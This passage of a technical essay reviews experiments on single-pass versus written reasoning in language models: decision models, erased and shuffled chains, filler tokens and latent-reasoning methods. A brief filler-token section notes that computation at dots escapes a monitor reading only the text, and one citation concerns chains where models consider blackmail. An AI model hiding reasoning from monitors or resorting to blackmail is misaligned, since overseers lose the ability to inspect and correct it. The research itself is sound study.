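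The open replicas don't have this problem. Kev, for example, is a fine-tuned version of the open Qwen models with a small added component that scores the options. The simplest replicas use an unmodified language model. The prompt lists the options under the letters A, B, C and so on and ends with "Answer:", and the replica compares the probabilities of the letters as the next token. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) found that this method, together with simple fine-tuning, matches or exceeds Jev's accuracy without any special architecture. Results on such models therefore describe ordinary language models that have to answer in one pass.

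### Sixteen updates of one user

In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Wang Yang and colleagues tested version 1.13 of Jev and 23 open configurations on artificial logs and records. The texts were 1,000 to 20,000 tokens long, and each question had 2 to 64 options. Every wrong option also appeared in the text, so a model could not rule any out without reading the text.

Jev always found one user's access code among other users' records, at every length and number of options tested. It also always correctly identified what had happened to a user on a particular day, in logs where many users joined and left projects.

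Jev also answered questions about which projects the user belonged to at the end of the same logs. It was perfect when the user had only one entry but made some mistakes with two. With sixteen entries, its accuracy was between 53% and 80%, depending on the length of the log, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. The average probability it gave the correct answer was only 0.93 at some settings where it made no mistakes, and about 0.5 with sixteen entries, so the ability seems to weaken gradually.

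Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, was much more accurate when it wrote out steps before answering. On logs of up to 8,000 tokens in which the user had at least two entries, it was right 77% of the time in one pass and 96% of the time with thinking.

Jev can also use somebody else's work, and it answered every question correctly when Yang and colleagues added a correct one-line summary of the user's projects to the log. But when the summary left out the last update, Jev chose the outdated answer in 61% to 100% of the cases where that answer was an option, even though the log contradicted it.

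### Similar records and essay text

Yang and colleagues tested whether this is a depth limit, since sixteen entries might seem to require sixteen steps. They changed the logs but kept the questions and options the same. The table gives accuracy with sixteen entries. The logs were up to 20,000 tokens long for Jev and up to 4,000 for the two Kev models.

| Version of the log | Jev | Kev-27B | Kev-4B |
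|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | 86% | 41% |
| Newest entry first | 61% | 80% | 4% |
| Only the user's own entries | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| The user's entries together at the end, after everyone else's | 64% | 100% | 29% |
| The same, with essay text in place of the other users' entries | 99% | 99% | 67% |

With only the user's own entries, Jev combined all sixteen without error. The last two rows give the most informative comparison because both versions have the same length and the sixteen entries in the same places. Jev got 64% right with other users' entries added and 99% right with essay text added. Both versions require the same number of steps, so the difference comes from *interference*, in which similar records make it harder to use the relevant ones.

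Attention's weighted averages suggest how this might happen. Suppose each of the user's entries gets 50 times the weight of an entry about somebody else. Sixteen of the user's entries then have a total weight of 800, while 400 entries about other people total 400, so a third of the weighted average describes the wrong people. Essay text would get almost no weight. A question about one day is easier because a single entry matches both the name and the date. This is only a guess, since nobody outside TypeSafe can inspect Jev's activations. Limits on communication don't obviously predict the difference, because the answer depends on the same sixteen entries in both versions.

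If interference is the problem, a model that can reason in writing can easily avoid it by first copying out the user's own entries, which turns the task into the version that Jev solves perfectly. An instruction to think step by step did not help Jev, which has nowhere to write the steps.

The result also narrows TypeSafe's own warning that Jev 1.13 loses accuracy as irrelevant material piles up, which Tech Trenches reports in *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence*. In these logs, thousands of tokens of irrelevant essay text did almost no harm.

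Interference explains only part of the errors smaller models make. Kev-4B got only 67% right even without any other users, so it also has trouble combining the entries. It got 4% right on reversed logs, far below guessing, which suggests that it treats the last line as the newest regardless of the dates.

The accuracies with sixteen entries also need some caution. One open model scored 80% on them, more than Jev on logs of the same length, although it was at chance when asked to find a single access code. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model prefers certain options. Some of the questions evidently have a pattern in their options that a model can exploit without reading the log, so comparing results for two entries with results for sixteen is risky. The comparison between essays and other users' entries is safer because the options are identical.

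### Chains of liars and swapped objects

Jev's perfect score on sixteen entries doesn't show that it can carry out sixteen serial steps. A user belongs to a project if the last entry about that user and that project is "joined", so a model can check every project at the same time, without working out the user's projects after each entry. The task involves many facts but requires few serial steps, so it can't reveal a depth limit.

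In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) tested Jev on two tasks whose steps do depend on each other. In a *liar chain*, each person says that another lies or tells the truth, and the question is whether the last person tells the truth. In the other task, five people swap objects in pairs, and the question is who ends up with a particular object. This resembles the products of rearrangements discussed earlier, because the effect of each swap depends on who holds the object at the time. The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-4B to answer both kinds of question in one pass, on examples with up to eight steps.

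| Steps | Jev, liars | Qwen3.5-4B, liars | Qwen3.5-4B, liars, four times the training | Jev, swaps | Qwen3.5-4B, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| 2 | 86% | 99% | 99% | 43% | 100% |
| 3 | 63% | 89% | 94% | 24% | 93% |
| 4 | 57% | 75% | 89% | 21% | 65% |
| 6 | 45% | 59% | 66% | 25% | 50% |
| 8 | 48% | 52% | 55% | 21% | 39% |

Guessing gives 50% on the liar chains and 20% on the swaps, so Jev was close to guessing after only three swaps. The longest of these texts had 336 tokens, far fewer than the logs, so length does not explain the errors. Interference could still explain some of them, because every text contained as many irrelevant steps as relevant ones. But Jev found single events without error among far more distracting entries, so the dependence between steps very probably matters too.

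How many steps a model can manage depends heavily on training. As far as is publicly known, TypeSafe did not train Jev for these tasks, and a 4-billion-parameter model trained on them managed many more steps. Training that model four times as long improved its results further. One of its three longer runs stayed at chance on the liar chains for the first 4,000 training steps and learned them only between steps 6,000 and 8,000. Stopping that run at step 4,000 would have made the task seem beyond the model, which is typical of a discovery limit.

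Even after longer training, the model stayed at chance on chains of 9 to 16 steps, which were longer than any in the training data. The cause may be a depth limit, or the model may have learned a method that works only for the lengths it saw. Berghaus, Zela and colleagues (2026) report in *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping* that decision models can chain more statements when trained to run their middle layers several times.

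### Real decisions graded by thinking tokens

Artificial logs may not resemble the decisions people give these models, so Yang and colleagues collected 1,131 questions from four public sources: JevBench, a test for decision models with easy, original and hard parts; PubMedQA, which has questions about medical research; Banking77, which sorts bank customers' messages into 77 categories; and HelpSteer2, which has ratings of how helpful answers are.

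Qwen3.8-27B was the reference model for measuring how much reasoning each question needs. A question is *one-pass solvable* if this model answers it correctly in a single forward pass, and otherwise it *needs reasoning*. The *demand* of a question is the median number of thinking tokens the model uses when it thinks first and answers correctly, over ten attempts.

They dropped all 300 HelpSteer2 questions because no model did clearly better on them than a baseline that always gives the most common rating. They also dropped 93 questions that Qwen3.8-27B answered correctly in at most five of its ten attempts with thinking. Of the remaining 738 questions, 646 were one-pass solvable and 92 needed reasoning.

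Jev got 97.5% of the first group right but only 74% of the second. Its accuracy also fell as questions took more thinking tokens, from 99% on those that took fewer than 250 to 50% on those that took more than 4,000. Yang and colleagues conclude that Jev cannot make decisions that a language model makes only by writing out intermediate steps.

### Thirty-four questions

That conclusion is too strong. Jev correctly answered 68 of the 92 questions they labeled as needing reasoning. Part of the gap also comes from how they chose those questions. Qwen3.8-27B got them wrong in a single pass, and similar models tend to make similar mistakes. If it had failed because of odd wording, Jev would probably do worse on them too, and the result would look the same. The open models all show a gap of 21 to 38 points, but most of them are built on Qwen models, several on Qwen3.8-27B itself, so their agreement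 adds little evidence.

We can use the published percentages and error counts to work out where the gap comes from. The table shows how many questions Jev got right.

| Source | Qwen3.8-27B right in one pass | Qwen3.8-27B wrong in one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hard part of JevBench | 66 of 74 (89%) | 13 of 34 (38%) |
| Everything else | 564 of 572 (99%) | 55 of 58 (95%) |

Outside the hard part of JevBench, Jev correctly answered 55 of the 58 questions that supposedly needed reasoning. Most of these came from Banking77, where the task is to recognise what a customer wants. The single-pass score for each category depended on the probability of all the words in its name, and Qwen3.8-27B may well have failed there because of this scoring method. So nearly the whole gap comes from the 34 questions in the hard part, and with so few, the 95% interval for Jev's 38% accuracy on them runs from about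 24% to 55%.

Using the thinking model to select the questions also made that model look better. On the 831 questions left after dropping only HelpSteer2, it scored 88.9% and Jev scored 86.0%. Dropping the other 93 questions raised these scores to 99.0% and 94.6%. Dropping them is reasonable because the official answer is often wrong when two quite different methods agree on another answer. Jev was marked wrong on 76 of the 93, and on 68 of those it gave the same answer as most of the thinking model's attempts.

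Grading by thinking tokens avoids one of these problems, because it doesn't depend on which models failed in a single pass. But a model may also write at length because a question is ambiguous, or because it keeps checking an answer it already has. The token count may therefore be much higher than the model needed.

A comparison within one model gives better evidence that these questions benefit from written steps. On all 111 questions in the hard part of JevBench, before any exclusions, Qwen3.8-27B got 66.7% right in one pass and 97.3% with thinking. With thinking switched off but text allowed before the answer, it got 97.6%. Comparing only thinking on and thinking off would have shown no gain from reasoning, although writing before answering raised the score by about 31 points over a single pass.

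*LLM-as-Jev* (2026) tested the smaller Qwen3.5-4B with different limits on its thinking tokens, each of which adds a forward pass. Up to 256 tokens brought no significant gain, because the model used them to restate the task. Accuracy on JevBench rose steadily beyond 512 tokens and reached 94.8% at 4,096, with most of the improvement on hard questions that take several steps.

Many of the hard JevBench questions involve rules, dates and short calculations. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that Jev's answers to numerical questions were usually close to the exact value but rarely equal to it, whereas models that reason before answering gave the exact value. A single pass seems good at estimating but much worse at exact arithmetic.

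### A backbone trained to reason

Some of a model's ability to reason in writing might carry over to its immediate answers. Yang and colleagues tested this by training Kev from two versions of the same Qwen3.5 model. The *base* version had only learned to predict text, while the other had been trained further to think before answering. They used the same recipe for both and repeated each run three times.

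| Starting model | All real questions | Questions that need reasoning | Logs, two or more entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, base | 87.2% | 54% | 70% |
| 4B, trained to reason | 87.4% | 58% | 50% |
| 9B, base | 90.1% | 60% | 76% |
| 9B, trained to reason | 90.1% | 59% | 71% |

The version trained to reason did no better on the real questions, and the small differences on those that need reasoning could be due to chance. It did worse on the logs, by 20 points for the smaller model. The base version also did better on the logs when Yang and colleagues read the answers straight from the two versions without training them as decision models. On logs of up to 8,000 tokens, the 4B base model got 63% right and the version trained to reason got 39%, so the loss seems to come from the earlier training.

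This is expected if training in written reasoning mainly teaches a model to write useful steps. The model is rewarded for chains that lead to the right answer, and nothing rewards it for learning to do the same work silently. The experiment can't show that a single pass has no room for that work, because the model wasn't trained to do it there. Both versions have the same layers, so a depth limit and a discovery limit both predict roughly equal scores on the real questions. Neither explains the drop on the logs, since extra training shouldn't remove layers or make it harder to find a method the base model already had. The drop may instead occur because the model isn't used to being forced to give short answers, which Ward and colleagues suspected in reasoning models.

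## Removing or altering the written reasoning

Comparing a model's answers with and without reasoning measures the gain from reasoning, but not how much the written text contributes to it. To test the text's contribution, researchers let a model finish its chain of thought, change the chain, and make the model answer from the changed version. If the model worked out the answer by writing, replacing the chain with meaningless text should lower its accuracy to the level it reaches without reasoning. If it already had the answer before writing the chain, its accuracy should not drop.

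A model that has to answer after an empty chain is answering directly, so the resulting loss of accuracy is the same as the reasoning gain and has the same possible causes. Changes that keep part of the chain are more informative because they show what the model relies on when it answers.

### Erased chains on MATH-500 and AIME

He and colleagues tested four open reasoning models. Three were Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters that DeepSeek had *distilled* from its reasoning model R1, meaning it trained them on R1's output. The fourth was Qwen3-32B. All four attempted MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and Qwen3-32B also attempted problems from the harder AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025. Each model first wrote a chain of reasoning of up to 8,192 or 16,384 tokens. The researchers then overwrote the chain, closed the thinking block and started the final answer for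 the model, which could not reopen the block.

Researchers replaced the models' chains of thought with filler of the same length, random tokens, or repetitions of the question, or left the reasoning block empty. With filler, the models' scores on MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's score fell by 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025. Results from the four methods differed by no more than 11 points.

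The remaining accuracy on MATH-500 was 13% to 33%, highest for the largest model. He et al. call this the part of the benchmark that the models solve without any serial computation, which is an overstatement because a single pass can carry out several serial steps in its layers. The Necessity theorem doesn't help interpret the loss either, since nobody knows the ceiling of these benchmarks. But the results do show that the chains contribute substantially to the answers. If the models could have produced most of the answers before writing any reasoning, their accuracy would have fallen much less.

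### Answers that appear partway through

Keeping the beginning of a chain shows when the answer becomes available. He and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's chains on AIME 2024 at three points:

| Share of the chain kept | Correct answers | Kept text contains the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

The model seems to find an answer already in the text rather than finish the reasoning itself. It was right slightly less often than the kept text contained the answer, and it should have been right more often than that if it could do the last quarter of the work in a single pass.

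These averages don't prove that the same problems account for the results in both columns. He and colleagues did not store the chains, so nobody can check this. They counted the answer as present if the number appeared anywhere, even in an unrelated calculation. The table covers only 30 problems, with four attempts each.

Models do better with a partial chain of reasoning on easier problems. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off chains from the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models distilled from R1, using translated AIME problems and MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school problems in 11 languages. With no chain, the models solved about 20% of the MGSM problems in English and several other widely used languages, but they solved almost none of the AIME problems until they were given most of the chain.

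The researchers also averaged accuracy over all the points where they cut the chain. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.75 on MGSM in English and 0.18 on AIME in English. When they counted only correct answers that had not yet appeared in the kept text, the scores fell to 0.53 on MGSM and 0.06 on AIME. The model did worse in languages with less training data. On MGSM in Swahili, it scored 0.38 by the first measure and 0.30 by the second.

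Liu and colleagues conclude that the chain mainly reveals an answer the model has already computed internally. I don't think the MGSM results show this. Without a chain, the model failed on about four problems in five, even in the languages where it did best. Half a chain already contains several intermediate results, and the model may need only one more addition, so it can give the answer before the chain reaches it without having computed it at the start.

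Some chains of reasoning continue long after the answer appears. Nemotron-32B, a model trained with rewards for its reasoning, often wrote the correct answer in about the first 20% of its sentences and spent the rest reconsidering it. Cutting most of such a chain could leave accuracy unchanged, but that wouldn't show that the opening was unnecessary.

A model may also remember a published answer instead of computing it. To check this, Liu and colleagues took MGSM problems that a model had solved at least once in ten attempts without a chain of thought, and changed one number in each. For about 30% of these problems, the model still gave the old answer at least once in ten attempts. Some of these repeats don't indicate memorization, because roughly 10% of the changes left the correct answer the same. The researchers see the problems where the old answer never appeared as evidence that the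 models mostly recompute. But a different answer may still be wrong, and they did not report how often the models found the new correct answer. Reworded problems with the same numbers provide better evidence, because the 32-billion-parameter model usually still solved them without a chain of thought.

### Shuffled sentences and shuffled tokens

If the model only has to find a stated answer in a finished chain, the order of the sentences should hardly matter. He and colleagues shuffled the sentences, and accuracy changed by at most 4.5 points on every model and benchmark. The order presumably mattered a great deal while the model was writing, because each step could draw on the ones before it. In the finished chain, a sentence that states the result is just as useful at the top as at the bottom. This fits the Locality theorem, according to which the last pass needs to do no serial work.

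Shuffling individual tokens reduced accuracy to about the level of an empty chain, 0% on AIME and 33% on MATH-500, even though the correct answer appeared as a string in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. He et al. explain that the model would have to put the tokens back in order, which is serial work that one pass can't do.

A simpler explanation is that the model can no longer identify which number is the answer. The sentence "So the total is 42" marks 42 as the answer wherever it appears, but shuffling the individual tokens leaves 42 loose among hundreds of other numbers. Even unlimited serial computation might not recover the original order, since the same tokens can form many different texts.

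By the paper's own theory, such a drop is not evidence of anything about the chain. He and colleagues proved this by building two models that write identical chains for the A5 word problem, which is to find the product of a list of rearrangements. Each chain ends with many copies of the answer. One model answers with the most common token in its chain, so it still got everything right after shuffling. The other checks that the chain has its usual form and gives a fixed answer if it doesn't, so shuffling reduced it to chance, although both models had the same information. However, when the researchers trained two models of different depth on another model's chains, shuffling affected both in much the same way, so ordinary training may not produce such extreme differences.

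### Rotations described in words

Because researchers know the limits on computing products of rearrangements, He and colleagues also gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the A5 problem in words. An object starts in one of 60 named orientations, such as "Upright-North", and undergoes a series of rotations. For each rotation, the prompt includes the resulting orientation for each of the 60 orientations the object could be in. The model has to name the final orientation.

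The researchers used the same 60 names for the dial (Z60) and for A4×Z5 and changed only the table of results. Both have a ceiling of 100%. The researchers also added two more controls, a coin that is flipped or left alone at each step and a count of marked items in a text. The table gives Qwen3-32B's accuracy with its own chain and, after the slash, with filler of the same length.

| Task | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
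|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 62% / 1% | 37% / 2% | 29% / 1% | 4% / 2% |
| Dial with 60 positions | 60% / 1% | 32% / 1% | 14% / 1% | 1% / 1% |
| A4×Z5 | 65% / 3% | 45% / 3% | 24% / 1% | 4% / 3% |
| Coin | 64% / 56% | 73% / 51% | 72% / 44% | 91% / 48% |
| Counting marked items | 99% / 97% | 99% / 65% | 97% / 38% | 97% / 17% |

On A5, every model scored at most 3% with filler or with no chain, against 1.7% for guessing, which is consistent with the predicted collapse to the ceiling. But accuracy collapsed just as completely on the dial, where the ceiling is 100%, so a depth limit on A5 can't explain the whole pattern. He and colleagues had expected almost no loss on the dial and A4×Z5, and they report that this expectation failed. They point out that the theorems limit how well a model can do without its chain but don't predict how far its accuracy will fall when the ceiling is 100%.

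The wording probably matters. In the earlier experiments, small transformers could learn from many examples which token stood for which position on the dial. A Qwen model gets only a table of orientation names, and it would have to work out from the table that they behave like a dial before it could use the counting shortcut. He et al. conclude that the models work through all three groups one rotation at a time.

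Even that method takes only four lookups for the shortest lists, and a 32-billion-parameter model probably has enough layers to do four in one pass. Four-layer transformers with the right training followed about 30 rearrangements in one pass, and Kimi answered 81% of four-hop questions directly when the facts were in its prompt. More likely, the model never learned to do this kind of lookup without writing out the steps, or it can't pick the right entries out of 60-entry tables.

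The coin task shows that answering habits can also produce a score near chance. Four steps allow only 16 sequences, so a very shallow circuit could store all the answers. With filler, the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models all scored 46%, 49%, 47% and 49% at the four lengths. Models of different sizes would be unlikely to make the same number of mistakes at every length if they were computing the answers, so they probably all gave the same answer every time.

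Even with a full chain, the models' accuracy is too low to show that they can do the task reliably. Qwen3-32B scored 62% on four rotations, which would mean about 89% accuracy per rotation if errors were independent. At that rate it would score 38% on eight rotations and 15% on sixteen, but it scored 29% and 4%. The 2,048-token limit may explain the steeper decline. Chains helped only from 512 tokens on, although naming four orientations would take far fewer, so the models evidently spent most of their tokens on something else. He et al. link the decline to their Depth theorem, but running out of tokens would have the same effect.

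### Dots in place of steps

He and colleagues used filler as blank text, but a model can use the extra positions. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed how with a small transformer and a problem called 3SUM. In the problem's simplest form, the model gets a list of digits and has to say whether any three add up to a multiple of ten. For 1, 4, 5 and 8 the answer is yes, because 1 + 4 + 5 = 10.

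The list has six pairs, so six dots are enough to check all the pairs at the same time. At one dot, a layer adds 1 and 4, and the next layer checks for a 5. The last position only has to check whether any dot found a match. On a version with longer items, the four-layer model reached 100% with dots but did poorly without them, even after five times as many training steps.

The model learned to use the dots only because its training also included written chains that listed the sums of the pairs. These sums don't depend on one another, so the model could learn to compute them in parallel. Training on chains in which later steps built on earlier ones didn't teach it to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues also noted that the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had gained nothing from filler on ordinary benchmarks. A related method adds *pause tokens*, which are special tokens without content,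 during training. This improved results when developers used the tokens from the start of pretraining, but results were mixed when they introduced them only in fine-tuning.

Later proofs showed that such tokens let a model do more computation in parallel but add no serial steps. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that a fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many of them can solve exactly the problems in TC0. If the model stores numbers at constant precision, the class is AC0 instead, and *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that such models can solve strictly fewer problems without the extra tokens. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that these results hold for different kinds of attention and different widths.

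Large models have since begun to benefit from filler without any special training. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots, counting or the alphabet between a question and its answer and tested two open models:

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |
| Adding two recalled numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
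| Finding a letter in a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |

The equations have to be solved in order because each uses a value from the one before. Filler nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy without adding layers, so the model must already have had enough layers for the additional problems it solved. Its failures on those problems without filler had another cause, such as too few positions to work in. An improvement with filler is therefore evidence against a shortage of layers, but a lack of improvement proves little because the model may not have learned to use the extra positions.

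Brauer and colleagues examined the activations with the *logit lens*, which shows the token the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. Without filler, the intermediate values of the equations appeared in successive layers at the answer position. With filler, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the filler dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before it was written. Filler thus seems to spread the usual single-pass computation over more positions rather than imitate a written chain of reasoning.

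The model also uses what it computes at the dots. The researchers ran two questions with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value, and copied the stored results at the dots from the first run into the second. In the second run, the answer to the first question rose from rank 236 to rank 15 among the possible outputs, and the model gave that answer in 6% of cases. Someone monitoring only the text could not detect this work from the dots. A decoding method that used only the activations, with a language model to interpret the candidates, recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases, though these tasks break into steps unusually cleanly.

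Not every large model benefits from filler. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition. The smaller Qwen models in He and colleagues' study did no better with filler than with an empty chain, so filler probably did not offset much of the loss there.

### A forced answer in an unfamiliar situation

Reasoning models rarely process thousands of dots in place of their own reasoning, and they normally control when they answer. A model tested this way might fail because the setup is unfamiliar, even if it could have computed the answer in a single pass.

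*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that artificial edits can mislead. The researchers studied chains in which models consider blackmail or whistleblowing, and inserted sentences that might dissuade them. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains had little effect. Continuations that the model generated itself, and that the researchers picked for the desired meaning, had a much larger effect, and some eliminated the behaviour entirely. The models could ignore an odd sentence and carry on, so artificial edits understated the influence of the chain. The models tested by He and colleagues could not carry on, so odd edits would more likely lower their accuracy and exaggerate how much they need their chains.

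This effect can be large. The table gives their MATH-500 accuracy results for two Qwen3 models after further training with rewards for correct answers.

| Content of the thinking block | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own chain | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| The same, sentences shuffled | 86.1% | 69.0% |
| The same, tokens shuffled | 33.2% | 7.9% |
| Nothing | 34.0% | 27.4% |
| Question repeated | 33.4% | 26.8% |
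| Filler | 31.6% | 18.8% |
| Random tokens | 30.0% | 15.7% |

Qwen3-8B scored much lower with shuffled tokens than with an empty block, and almost 12 points lower with random tokens. Strange text therefore lowers accuracy by itself, so the score with an empty block is the fairest estimate of direct accuracy. But both models still lost more than 50 points with an empty block, so strange text can't explain most of the loss.

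Shuffling the sentences in the chain is a good control for the effect of forcing an answer. The chain is just as artificial and the model has to answer just as abruptly, yet Qwen3-14B lost only about one point. The model can clearly handle the answer format when the chain contains the information it needs.

Models can also cope with irrelevant or false text in their reasoning if they can keep reasoning afterwards. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took chains from nine open models on 600 mathematics problems that all nine had solved. They inserted random characters, Wikipedia paragraphs, false facts or the start of an unrelated chain, then let the model continue. In most cases the models recovered almost perfectly, often after writing something like "Wait", though they sometimes needed far more tokens.

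Paraphrasing the chain did the most consistent harm, although it preserved the content. The paraphrases contained fewer expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style and often stopped much sooner. Performance can therefore drop after an edit even if the edit removed no information. In their other edits, von Recum and colleagues left most of the chain intact and gave the models many more passes to recover. Their results make it unlikely that odd text alone disables a model, but they don't show how well it could answer immediately.

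None of these controls show whether a model that has learned to reason in writing attempts the same work silently. The small transformers of He and colleagues suggest that it may not. Those trained to write chains failed on the dial when they had to answer without a chain, although they had enough layers to solve it that way. A released reasoning model could have similar unused capacity. To find out, an experimenter would have to train it to answer without its chain.

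## Adding hidden steps, or training the steps into one pass

One way to test for unused capacity is to train a model to do the reasoning steps without writing them out, keeping the number of layers fixed. If accuracy rises, the model already had enough layers, but its earlier training had not taught it to use them. Another experiment adds hidden steps, which give the model more serial computation without letting it write out its reasoning. A rise in accuracy with no other help means the model was short of serial computation. Most published methods make both changes at once, so the few experiments that make only one are the most useful.

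### School mathematics without written steps

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) compares several ways of replacing written steps with latent computation on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. In the paper's speed test, the methods CODI, PCCoT and FLaRe reached 91% to 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning, and Coconut reached 61%.

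These percentages make the methods look better than they are, because a model that answers immediately already solves more than half as many problems as one that writes out its reasoning. The table's last column shows how much of the reasoning gain each method recovers. The smallest model is from the Qwen 2.5 family, and the other two are from Llama 3.2.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1 billion | 3 billion | Share of the gain recovered at 3 billion |
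|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 27.3% | 35.0% | 39.2% | 0% |
| iCoT | 32.9% | 36.5% | 42.1% | 9% |
| Coconut | 28.2% | 36.1% | 45.3% | 18% |
| PCCoT | 30.6% | 53.4% | 57.4% | 55% |
| CODI | 39.1% | 55.6% | 59.5% | 61% |
| FLaRe | 53.8% | 59.1% | 65.2% | 78% |
| KaVa | 46.9% | 56.5% | 65.7% | 80% |
| Written chain | 59.7% | 62.5% | 72.4% | 100% |

iCoT is the only method here that teaches the steps without adding any serial computation. It comes from Deng, Choi and Shieber's *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024). A model first learns to write the full chain, and training then removes the chain a little at a time until only the answer is left. For 12 × 3, the model starts by writing 6 + 30 and then 36, and ends by writing 36 at once. An earlier method, in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trains an extra network to predict, from the question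 alone, the activations of a teacher model that works with written steps.

Coconut, by Hao and colleagues, adds serial computation. The model feeds the list of numbers from its top layer straight into the first layer at the next position, instead of writing a token. Each such list, called a *continuous thought*, gives the model another run through its layers. As *The Weight of Silence* (2026) points out, a continuous thought can in principle hold several possible next steps, because the model doesn't have to settle on a word. Training happens in stages, each replacing more of the written chain with continuous thoughts.

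CODI uses the same kind of feedback but is trained differently. *Learning When to Stop* (Ning, Kuo and Gomes, 2025) reports that the model processes each training problem once with the written chain and once with thoughts, and that training makes its activations just before the answer in the second run more like those in the first. PCCoT and KaVa each refine a fixed set of hidden positions, updating them all at once over a few rounds. FLaRe compresses each written chain into a code made of eight lists of 512 numbers. It then learns to produce such a code for a new question by refining random noise over several rounds, and it answers from the code.

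iCoT recovers little of the gain and most of the methods with extra serial steps recover much more, as one would expect if models lack serial computation. But Coconut also adds serial steps, and at 1 billion parameters it does no better than iCoT. CODI beats Coconut by 11 to 20 points with the same kind of feedback, so the teaching evidently matters a great deal.

### Baselines that move

The small differences in the table mean little because the baselines vary between papers. Three papers report scores for immediate answers from the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on versions of the same data. The model scored 35.0% in Ouali and colleagues' paper, 26.5% in Ning and colleagues' (who held back 15% of the data), and 28.8% in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026). iCoT's gain of 1.5 points at that size is much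 smaller than the spread between these baselines.

The written baseline in these comparisons is also lower than it could be. It is a model trained to write very short arithmetic steps, and it scores about 72% at 3 billion parameters. *INTACT* (Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.8% for the same Llama model without further training, when it reasons in its own words. A latent method that matches the short chains therefore still scores lower than the model can by writing.

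None of these scores is near 100%, so some errors with written steps come from misread questions or wrong arithmetic, which extra hidden steps wouldn't necessarily prevent. On MultiArith, an easier set of problems, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 98.3% with a chain and 96.7% without one, so there is almost no gain to explain. The models are also small. According to *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026), most earlier work that feeds activations back used models of at most 2 billion parameters.

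INTACT covers models of up to 8 billion parameters. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains a separate network of 107 million parameters to insert 16 latent vectors after the question. This raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 75.8% to 79.3%. But the model still writes out its reasoning afterwards, so the result doesn't show whether latent steps can replace written reasoning.

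### Thoughts from a different question

All the latent methods in the table train the model on written chains of thought, so it may have learned to do the steps in its ordinary layers, with the latent thoughts contributing little.

Ouali and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on its latent thought. They changed one number in a question to make a twin with a different answer, then inserted the latent thought that the model produced for the twin into the original question. If the answer depends on the thought, the model should give the twin's answer. It did so in 97% of cases with written chains, compared with 37% to 40% for two versions of FLaRe, 32% for CODI, 28% for PCCoT and 7% for Coconut.

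Some of these failures occurred because the thought for the twin was already wrong. On pairs where FLaRe had solved both questions, the answer followed the inserted thought in 76% to 91% of cases. CODI solves only about half of the problems, so its 32% is not as low as it looks. Coconut's 7% is low even for a model that solves about a third of them, which suggests that most of its correct answers don't depend on the thoughts.

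### One curriculum, with and without feedback

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of feeding a model's own activations back into it. They trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) with Coconut's staged curriculum. Their control kept the curriculum and the extra positions but filled those positions with learned tokens instead of the model's activations. This gave the control the same room for parallel computation but no extra serial steps. They used GSM8K and ProsQA, a task about following links through a graph.

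| Model | GSM8K | GSM8K, thoughts removed | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 41.9% | – | 79.0% | – |
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Same curriculum, no feedback | 26.4% | 21.4% | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 30.8% | 39.1% | 96.0% | 91.8% |

Feedback added 9.3 points on GSM8K, which is good evidence that the task needed more serial computation. It added only 2.6 points on ProsQA. The control there scored 95.4% with no extra serial steps, well above the model that wrote out its chain, and removing the thoughts made no difference. Training alone was therefore enough for ProsQA, though a researcher who had tested only Coconut might have credited its thoughts with the result.

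The last row shows how easily a test that removes a model's thoughts can mislead. Aswal and colleagues sometimes mixed examples from other stages into this model's training, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose by 8 points when they removed its thoughts. Those examples probably included full written chains, so the model may have gone back to writing out its steps. That would explain why it scored nearly as well as the model in the first row.

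### Six loops through the same layers

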